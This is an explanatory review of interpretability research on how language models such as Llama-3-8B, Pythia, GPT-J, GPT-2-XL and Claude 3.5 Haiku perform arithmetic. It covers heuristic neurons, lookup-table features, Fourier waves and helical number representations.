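With operands up to 300, Llama-3-8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. A prompt might match the labels of too few neurons. Or enough neurons might match but add too little to the correct answer's logit, because they activate too weakly or because their value vectors have a low logit for that answer.

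The researchers compared 50 prompts that the model answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, the prompts it gets wrong fit the labels of more neurons, which is evidence against the errors being caused by a shortage of heuristics. To test whether the neurons instead promote the correct answer too weakly, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation on the prompt by the logit of the correct answer in its value vector and added up the products. The total was slightly higher for the prompts that the model answers correctly.

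This is weak evidence for the second explanation because the difference is small and the sample is only 100 prompts. The paper also doesn't give the mix of operators in the sample, which could affect both comparisons because error rates differ so much between operators. A more basic problem is that the researchers measured only the support for the correct answer, while the model's output depends on that answer's lead over other candidates. In the worked example, 158 could keep its full total of 5 and still lose if an irregular value vector gave 168 an extra 2. If more neurons fit the wrongly answered prompts but the total boost is lower, each fitting neuron contributes less on average, so the label alone doesn't determine how much a neuron helps.

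Naganna and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the necessary neurons are present when the model fails. They looked for pairs of operands that Llama-3-8B handles correctly in a word problem or in Python code but not in a plain equation. They then took the neurons that all three formats share and copied their last-token activations from the successful run into the failed one. With a selection of about 50 top neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

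When the model got an equation wrong, the relevant neurons evidently had the wrong activations. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already worked out the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what went wrong earlier. It also doesn't use the labels, so any set of neurons that carries the answer should pass, whether or not those neurons follow simple rules.

### Earlier stages of training and other models

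A model might first learn one method of arithmetic and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues examined this possibility in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies, called checkpoints, from many stages of training. They worked back from the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, in intervals of 10,000 steps to step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they considered good at arithmetic.

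Over training, a gradually increasing share of the final model's heuristic neurons had their final labels. Each checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, so the researchers compared a circuit that kept all of a checkpoint's heuristic neurons with one that kept only those also found in the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. The others were less important and gradually fell out of use.

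At each checkpoint, the researchers also took 50 correctly answered prompts per operator and, for each prompt, ablated 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer that fit it. Ablating 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy far less. On their project page, the researchers conclude that another, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to exist.

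The experiment shows that the model depends on these neurons throughout the period. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses the same neurons, because ablation would disable that algorithm too. It also doesn't show what happened in the first 23,000 steps, when any early method that the model soon abandoned would most likely have existed.

Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic even at the end of training, when it correctly answers only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. It reaches 75% on division, but half of the usable division prompts have the answer 0. Because the researchers ablated neurons only on correctly answered prompts, the checkpoint results for subtraction cover only a small minority of subtraction prompts.

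Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on the final Pythia model, GPT-J (which gets 23% of additions right) and Llama-3-70B (97%). In all three, a small set of neurons in the middle and late layers was enough for high faithfulness, and removing the neurons that fit a prompt did more damage than removing a random set. Llama-3-70B most resembled Llama-3-8B and showed a stronger ablation effect than the two older models. The researchers suggest that its size and more modern training led to a more developed bag of heuristics.

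### Changing one digit of the answer

Ablating a neuron can show that it is necessary, but the resulting wrong answer could be any number. Du and colleagues set the harder goal of changing the model's answer in a chosen way, for example making Llama-3-8B answer "120 + 16 =" with 137 instead of 136. If a set of neurons represents "ends in 7", activating the set should make the last digit 7.

Only 20% of the 320 arithmetic neurons had passed the matching test, so the researchers ranked the neurons another way. For each place in the answer (ones, tens and hundreds), they trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from the activations of all 320 neurons. Each classifier was more than 90% accurate. It had one weight for each combination of neuron and digit, and the researchers ranked neurons by the absolute value of that weight. The classifiers' accuracy shows that the neurons together carry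 precise information about the digits, even though most of them match no digit rule individually. Many neurons that each slightly favour a digit can together identify it, even if each one falls below the 0.6 threshold for single neurons.

To change a digit in the model's answer, Du and colleagues set the 50 highest-ranked neurons for the current digit to zero. They then set each of the 50 highest-ranked neurons for the desired digit to its average activation on prompts whose answers have that digit. The desired digit appeared in 81.4% of cases for the ones place and 68.1% for the tens place, but only 39.0% for the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons per digit. In some failures the answer didn't change, and in others the model produced no number.

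The same method corrected 213 of 388 wrong predictions in the ones place, though the experimenter has to know the right digit in advance. The researchers also tried changing neurons associated with the operands' digits along with those for the result, which raised the success rate by 2 to 13 points on five pairs of digits where the method had worked badly. This is modest evidence that information about single operands influences the answer, as the account of indirect heuristics requires.

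The results were weaker in other models and for subtraction. The average success rate for the ones place was 49.4% in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama-3-70B. For subtraction in Llama-3-8B, it was 61.4% with 150 neurons per digit, and the classifiers did not reach 90% accuracy. Du and colleagues suspect that subtraction needs a different set of heuristics.

They explain the success of the top-ranked neurons with an analogy to radio channels. In a clean channel, the activations for one digit stand apart from those for the others. Neuron 28/10436, for instance, has clearly different activations when the result ends in 7. The researchers measured this separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

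SNR = (average for the digit − average for other digits) / √(variance for the digit + variance for other digits)

A ratio of 1 means that the averages differ by as much as the combined spread of the two groups, so the groups still overlap considerably. Higher-ranked neurons tended to have higher ratios. But when the researchers chose neurons by this ratio instead of by classifier weight, they had less control over the answer, probably because the ratio scores each neuron alone, while the classifier weights also reflect how the neurons complement one another.

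The most informative result for the types is the pattern of failures. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. Du and colleagues noticed that the method tends to fail when the two digits are far apart. Their results for the ones place make this clear if the digits are arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0:

| Steps apart on the circle | Average success rate |
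|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 62% |

The steady decline with distance between digits suggests that the neurons for a final digit also respond to the digits beside it, with 9 and 0 counting as neighbors. If each final digit had its own separate set of neurons, distance should make no difference. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with the helical representation of numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

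In the tens place, by contrast, changing a digit by an even amount worked in 77% of cases on average, and changing it by an odd amount worked in 61%. The neurons seem to treat two tens digits as more alike if both are even or both are odd. There would be no reason to expect this if the neurons simply catalogued ten separate tens digits.

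## Lookup-table features and the two paths of addition

The neuron types don't explain how the network combines the operands' last digits before a neuron for "result ends in 5" can respond. Two companion papers from Anthropic describe such an intermediate step in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and examines the same sum in more detail.

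### Features in place of neurons

The Anthropic researchers used features as their units instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Features are the units of a cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers trained as a substitute for the model's MLPs. A feature works much like a neuron, except that it is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a threshold, and it can add a further vector at each later layer. The transcoder was trained to match the outputs of the real MLPs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

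The substitute is imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for that model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as an error term, and keep the original attention patterns. This reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, though possibly by a different mechanism.

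An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the answer. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ measures how well the vectors that s adds match what t reads. The weights of all arrows into a feature add up to its pre-activation, much as earlier neurons contribute to the pre-activation of a later one.

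These graphs are too large to read even after the least influential features are removed, so the researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. They may group features that respond in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed. The supernodes therefore depend partly on judgement. But Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

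### How 36 and 59 become 95

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and examined the features active on the equals sign. They mapped each feature's activation on all 10,000 additions with operands from 0 to 99. They call this heat map an operand plot, and it is the same kind of map as a neuron's activation pattern. They used the plots to sort the features by role. Some respond to one operand, some to a combination of both (the lookup-table features), and others to the sum. Features within each role also differ in precision. In the labels below, "_" stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately".

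| Role | Label | Prompts that activate it | Shape on the operand plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operand | Add _9 | An operand ends in 9 | Evenly spaced stripes along the axes |
| One operand | Add ~57 | An operand is near 57 | A broad stripe |
| Lookup table | _6 + _9 | One operand ends in 6, the other in 9 | A grid of separate points |
| Lookup table | ~36 + ~60 | One operand is near 36, the other near 60 | A patch |
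| Sum | ~92 | The sum is near 92 | A diagonal band |
| Sum | _5 | The sum ends in 5 | Evenly spaced diagonal lines |
| Sum | _95 | The sum is 95 or 195 | Two diagonal lines |

On the digit path, features for the last digits of 36 and 59 activate "_6 + _9", which activates "sum ends in 5". On the size path, "add ~57" contributes to "~36 + ~60", which activates "sum near 92". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In the last layers both paths support the "_95" feature and the answer itself. Ameisen and colleagues' more detailed graph has a third path of intermediate precision, which also carries information about size.

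In written addition, 6 + 9 makes 15, and the 1 carries into the tens column. Haiku's digit path drops this 1, but the size path makes up for it by estimating the whole sum. That estimate has to be within about 5 of the true value, or the nearest number with the right last digit would be wrong by 10.

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the attribution graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

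### Why addition needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues show with a short argument why a feature can't respond to a sum directly. Suppose its pre-activation is one number that depends on the first operand plus another that depends on the second, p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b). Then

p(36, 59) + p(37, 58) = p(36, 58) + p(37, 59)

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature for "sum ends in 5" would have to be active on both prompts on the left. Its pre-activation would then exceed the threshold on at least one of the prompts on the right as well, but those sums are 94 and 96. They call this the parallelogram constraint.

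A lookup-table feature can satisfy the constraint because it responds to only one combination. If u is 1 for numbers ending in 6, v is 1 for numbers ending in 9, each is 0 otherwise and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are 1. A later feature can then add up the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Ameisen and colleagues found connections of this kind when they examined the weights between features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions. Features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The structure therefore isn't specific to 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues suggest replacing the "bag of heuristics" with a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules about the operands feed more complex rules about the result.

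The constraint also applies to some lookup features. Lindsey and colleagues describe "_6 + _9" as active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order. By the same equation, a feature active on both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 must also be active on 36 + 36 or 59 + 59. Either earlier layers have already partly combined the two numbers, or the feature is also active on inputs that its label leaves out.

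A gated neuron like those in Llama 3 can avoid the constraint because its activation is the product of two terms. Take the prompts 36 + 59, 37 + 58, 36 + 58 and 37 + 59. Suppose x·g, the term that goes through the nonlinearity, is 10, 10, 30 and −10 on these prompts, and x·k is 1, 1, 0 and 2. Both terms satisfy the equation, since 10 + 10 = 30 − 10 and 1 + 1 = 0 + 2. But x·k is 0 on the third prompt, and the nonlinearity turns the −10 on the fourth into almost zero, so the product is large only for the two prompts whose sum is 95. A model with gated neurons may therefore have less need for separate lookup units.

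### Disturbing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed one supernode at a time and measured the effect on later features and on the answer. They set each feature in the supernode to the negative of its normal activation, which is a stronger disturbance than ablation.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either operand also suppressed "_6 + _9", "sum ends in 5" and "_95", but left "sum near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the operands' approximate sizes weakened the lookup and sum features on the size path but did not affect the digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

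The changes in the answer are harder to interpret. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made Haiku confidently answer 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. When they suppressed "_6 + _9" itself, the model's probability spread over about five numbers, as one would expect if only the size estimate remained.

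Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic, because the method holds the model's early layers at fixed values during an intervention, so direct effects on features in those layers must match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the experiments show the direction of an effect better than its usual size.

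### The same feature outside written sums

If "_6 + _9" adds digits, it should also be active where a text requires addition without asking for it. Lindsey and colleagues found several such cases among the passages that activate it. In a table of astronomical measurements where each observation lasts 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active just before the end time of an observation that ran from minute 6 to minute 45. It is also active in a financial table where costs rise by roughly 9,000 per row, for example from 26,880 to 35,820.

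Academic citations are a less obvious case. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Haiku predicts the year in a citation of that volume, its attribution graph contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. These features combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

The researchers also tested this case by intervention. Suppressing "_6 + _9" changed the predicted year, mostly through its effect on later sum features. Replacing it with the feature for "_9 + _9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. This replacement is more convincing than the suppression experiments on 36 + 59 because the choice of feature determines in advance which digit should appear.

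A lookup feature can also supply an intermediate result. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to the type of expression and favor the paths that use 9 as an input to the multiplication, and Haiku correctly continues with 27.

These selected examples show that Haiku can reuse an addition feature in very different texts, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

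### Digit detectors among ordinary neurons

A transcoder is a trained approximation, so its features might not correspond to anything in the original model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar units among the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the same 10,000 additions, reworded as questions to an assistant.

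For each neuron and prompt, the researchers computed an attribution score by multiplying the neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the model's top logits depend on it. They then used the AUROC to measure how well this score separates prompts with a given property, such as a sum ending in 1, from all others. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the property has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without it. A neuron unrelated to the property gets 0.5. Values near 0 are as informative as values near 1, because they mean the neuron's score is reliably lower when the property holds. Unlike the matching score of Nikankin and colleagues, the AUROC has the same chance level for every rule.

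Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron with an AUROC above 0.9 for each of the ten possible last digits of the sum. Neuron 21/10677 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1, and neuron 28/10436 reached 0.990 for sums ending in 7. Du and colleagues had linked neuron 28/10436 in Llama-3-8B to the digit 7.

Detectors for the tens digit generally had noisier maps. One of them, neuron 28/9549, scored 0.891 for sums with a 1 in the tens place. Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons estimate the overall size of the sum instead of computing the digit.

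They also tested remainders after division by 2 through 9. One neuron, 21/9178, distinguished odd from even sums, and one in the final layer responded to whether the sum was divisible by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, every neuron scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue includes rules for these moduli. This result casts some doubt on those rules for sums in addition, but it doesn't bear on operands or other operators.

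A neuron can reach an AUROC of 0.9 for a digit without detecting that digit alone. A neuron that responded equally to sums ending in 0 and in 1, and to no others, would score 0.94 for each. Several of the reported neurons look like this. Neuron 20/3964 scored 0.912 for sums ending in 6 and 0.924 for sums ending in 7, and 19/12494 scored 0.906 for 0 and 0.869 for 1. Both pairs are adjacent digits, as the digit-changing experiments of Du and colleagues would suggest.

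Arora and colleagues didn't replicate the two-path account as a whole. They list neurons only for properties of the sum and report no lookup-table or one-operand neurons. Their search was poorly suited to finding lookup neurons. Of the 1,000 additions whose sum ends in 5, only 200 combine a 6 with a 9, so a perfect "_6 + _9" neuron would have an AUROC of 0.6 for sums ending in 5, below the 0.8 they required for their list. They also report no connections between neurons and no interventions for addition, so their only evidence that these neurons affect the answer is the attribution scores.

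### A type missing from the catalogue

Range, modulo and pattern rules each set a condition on one number, whereas a lookup-table rule combines two conditions, one on each operand. These restrict the result, since operands ending in 6 and 9 always give a sum ending in 5, but most sums ending in 5 come from other digits. Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue has no such rule, and its only rule relating the two operands is "identical operands".

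Their matching program would probably miss a lookup neuron or mislabel it. With operands up to 300, 9,060 additions have a result ending in 5, and 1,800 of these add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A neuron active on exactly those 1,800 prompts, with small random values elsewhere, would score about 0.26 on "result ends in 5", far below the threshold of 0.6. However, for rules about the result, the program also multiplies the neuron's activation by its value vector's logits. If the neuron were slightly active on every prompt and promoted numbers ending in 5, other prompts with such results would fill the remaining top-ranked places, and the program could label it a result neuron.

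Ameisen and colleagues made the same mistake by eye when they had only samples of ordinary text. They took a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because numbers ending in 5 tended to come right after the text where it was active. The operand plot let them tell the two apart.

A lookup feature may not have a matching neuron in the model, because one feature can represent the combined effect of many neurons. How narrow the features are also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

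## How numbers are represented by waves and helices

Every neuron and feature described so far computes its activation from the model's internal state, so how that state encodes numbers determines what each one can respond to. Du and colleagues' experiments on changing digits suggested that the ten possible final digits lie on a circle. Researchers who directly examined the vectors for numbers found several such circles at once, with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

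### Finding waves in a list of vectors

A model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding. If you take the first entry of the embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999, you get a list of 1,000 values that you could plot like a sound recording. A Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. For N numbers with embeddings e(0) to e(N − 1), the transform at frequency ν = 1/T is

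F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn)

where the sum runs over all N numbers. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so it detects a wave of period T wherever its peaks lie. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that period, added up over all entries of the embedding.

An entry that was 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones would have all its power at period 2. An entry that depended only on a number's last digit would repeat every ten numbers, so it could contain only a constant and waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A spike is a period with much more power than the periods around it.

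Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2-XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other pretrained models had similar spikes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's internal state after the first layer. Their period-2 spike appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers but not 361, probably because a Fourier transform over an odd number of values has no wave of period exactly 2. They treated the spectrum as preliminary and relied on interventions to show that the model uses this period.

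### What the waves do in GPT-2

To see how waves contribute to an answer, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (trained the finished model further) on one task, adding numbers up to 260 in prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model reached 99.74% accuracy on additions held back from training.

They then applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP separately. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. The attention output in layer 40 favored numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Most MLPs also favored numbers close to 108.

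These logits form a list over the possible answers from 0 to 520, so they have a Fourier transform too. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to identify 108. The wave of period 520 has one broad peak near, but not exactly at, 108. The wave of period 2 peaks at every even number, including 108. The combined wave is highest where the broad peak and the peaks of the short waves coincide. When the researchers kept only the period-2 wave in the layers' outputs, the answer was correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. With only the period-520 wave, fewer than 4% of answers were exactly right, but the wrong ones clustered around the correct sum.

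In the main test, the researchers removed a range of waves from the outputs of every attention layer, every MLP or both. They replaced each output with the nearest vector whose logits contained none of those waves. They counted waves with periods above about 10 as low-frequency and the rest as high-frequency.

| Filtered layers | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
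|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the model's errors were multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in attention, every error was smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and that attention mainly determines its last digit. Haiku's size path and digit path have similar roles.

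The split between sizes and last digits is more convincing than the split between MLPs and attention. Removing the high frequencies from attention lowers accuracy by 21 points, and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73, so each kind of layer can partly make up for the other. Filtering also shows only which layers write a wave into the logits, and an earlier layer may have computed it. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found late attention heads that take information about the sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the logits. Filtering attention would disable these heads even though the MLPs had done the addition.

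Models without fine-tuning show the same spikes. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, four worked examples in the prompt and found spikes near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the outputs of their late layers. For closed models, they could examine only the wrong answers. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those of Google's PaLM-2. This is weak evidence for waves, because a model that adds digit by digit and fails to carry would also be off by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for missed carries in GPT-J, where 46% of the wrong answers were 10 too low. These errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so missed carries don't explain them.

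Pretraining on ordinary text mattered a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random starting values, it reached 94.44% accuracy and developed no spikes. All its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct sum, as expected of a model that estimates size well but has no separate check on the last digit. The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from scratch. It reached 100% in all five training runs when its number embeddings were copied from the pretrained model and held fixed. The pretrained embeddings evidently contain something that makes addition easier to learn, but because they were copied whole, this result doesn't show that the waves are responsible.

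### The generalized helix

Short waves repeat too often to represent size, but GPT-J's state also has a straight component. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the direction in which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component, rises almost in a straight line with the number. Across 0 to 360 this line has a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore restricted their analysis to operands below 100, and combined the line and the waves in one formula:

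h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

Here h(a) is the internal state at the token for the number a, and B(a) is a column of 2k + 1 values, one for the line and two for each of the k periods. The matrix C assigns each value a direction in the state.

With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. The cosine and sine trace a circle once every T numbers while the linear term moves along the axis. If T is 10, then 8, 18 and 28 lie directly above one another. The generalized helix has a circle for each of several periods, and all the circles share one linear term. Kantamneni and Tegmark used four periods, of which 2, 5 and 10 had spikes. They chose the fourth, 100, partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10, so that choice is partly an assumption.

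For the number 68, the column is

B(68) = [68, 1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, 0.31, −0.95, −0.43, −0.90]

with the pairs in order of period. For 78, only the first entry and the last two change, because 68 and 78 have the same position on the circles for 2, 5 and 10.

To fit C, the researchers recorded GPT-J's state at the first operand's token and reduced it from 4,096 entries to 100 principal components. This loses no information, because the operand's 100 possible values produce only 100 different states. They then used linear regression to find the matrix, with 100 rows and 2k + 1 columns, that best reproduced these states from B(a), and converted each column back to the full 4,096 entries. They tried every combination of one to four of the periods.

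Because a good fit alone would not show that the model uses the helix, they also used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a different first operand, a′ + b, and replaced the state at a′ with the helix's approximation of the state for a. The score is the resulting increase in the logit of a + b, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the helix with the full original state, the same number of principal components, the circles alone, and a polynomial in a with the same number of terms. The table gives each version's score at its best layer, and the helix uses all four periods.

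| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

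For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the full state's effect, while nine principal components recover 74%. The first nine principal components preserve as much of the variation between the states as any nine dimensions can, so the helix must reproduce the states less accurately overall. Since it still restores more of the right answer, it captures the part of the state that addition depends on. Only eight of the helix's nine functions contribute, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

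On three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components. For the equation x − a = 0, the helix recovers only 68% of the full effect, even though the model just has to repeat a. For division by 5, where the size of a matters most, a polynomial does as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the state probably contains structure that the helix misses.

Several controls support the result for addition. Helices fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat principal components on the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's dimensions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. The fits for operands also worked in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

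They suspect that models use circles because a line is too imprecise. To test this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. Neighboring numbers are so close together on the line that small deviations change the answer.

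### Spikes without readable remainders

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that spikes are an unreliable sign that a model has learned something about remainders, though many researchers have treated them as evidence of this. The paper reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including recent transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign one vector to each word. The spikes appeared even when the researchers used no model and represented each number only by how often it occurs in the training text. A number's count can't identify its last digit, but the counts vary periodically from number to number, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

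The researchers therefore added a second test. They trained a linear probe to predict n modulo T from the embedding of n, and checked it on numbers left out of its training. To compare different values of T, they used Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1, or 100%. Spectral convergence is the appearance of spikes, and geometric convergence is the appearance of remainders that a linear probe can decode.

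A controlled comparison used several models of about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 10, the transformer reached a κ of 85% (an accuracy of 87%). An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance even though its embeddings had more power at period 10. The transformer had the advantage of being trained with Muon, a newer method than the AdamW used for the LSTM. When trained with AdamW, the transformer had a κ of 72%, still far above the LSTM's.

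Their Theorem 1 explains how a representation can have the power without the readable remainders. It sorts the numbers from 0 to N − 1 into T classes by remainder, where T divides N, and defines Φ as the total power at period T and its harmonics, which are T/2, T/3 and so on. A short calculation shows that Φ/N equals the variance of the class averages around the overall average. The theorem has two parts:

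1. If Φ = 0, no linear probe can classify n modulo T better than chance.
2. For any T of at least 2, however large a value of Φ one demands and however small a margin ε one allows, there are embeddings with more power than that for which no linear classifier exceeds an accuracy of 1/T + ε.

The first part needs a qualification, because another linear rule might still do better than a probe trained by logistic regression, as theirs were. If Φ is zero, all class averages are equal, and logistic regression can't learn to tell the classes apart. But suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the one-entry embeddings −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0. The embeddings of the even numbers and those of the odd numbers both average 0, yet the rule "even if below −0.5" is right for five of the six numbers.

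For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single entry. They write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before it, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

With T = 10, the number 47 has r = 7 and m = 4, so its embedding is 7A + 4B. Every class contains the same values of m, so B shifts all class averages equally and only A affects the power Φ. If B is tiny, numbers with the same last digit form tight clusters that a linear classifier can separate. If B is larger than (T − 1)A, the numbers lie in their natural order and their last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each, so it gets one number right in every complete run of ten within an interval. For 1,000 numbers, its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, although Φ is the same as when B is tiny.

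The ordinary number line is one case of this construction, since A = 1 and B = 10 give e(n) = n. This case also shows a gap between the theorem and the observation it is meant to explain. The number line has plenty of power at period 10 but no spike there, because its power declines smoothly from long periods to short ones. Whenever B is greater than (T − 1)A, the power at period 10 is at most 23% above the surrounding trend. The theorem therefore proves only that power isn't enough. The evidence that a visible spike isn't enough comes from the LSTM and the raw frequencies.

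A probe's success depends on how far apart the class averages are compared with the spread inside each class, along the best direction. For the LSTM at period 10, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller than for the transformer. Its periodic signal lay in directions where numbers with the same last digit also differed greatly. When the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as a transformer's layers do, the LSTM's κ rose from chance to 39% at period 10 and 85% at period 2.

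### Where the waves come from

Fu and colleagues changed the training text in various ways to find out which information the transformer needs. Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every case, but the probes did not always succeed:

| Training text | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers can influence one another | 77% |
| Only 64 tokens of context | 72% |
| No number can influence another | 45% |
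| Only 2 tokens of context | 41% |
| Numbers exchanged for a sequence from other documents | 29% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The frequency with which numbers appear in text is enough to produce spikes. For their last digits to be readable, the model also needs to learn which words and other numbers each number appears with. The researchers then fine-tuned the first and last of these models on additions of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on unchanged text learned much faster, although both had begun with spikes. This suggests that spikes alone don't explain the success of copied embeddings in GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because random replacement also destroys everything else the text could teach about numbers.

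A theory of why such company produces waves comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from word-embedding methods, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These methods approximately reproduce a table M with an entry for every pair of words i and j:

M(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

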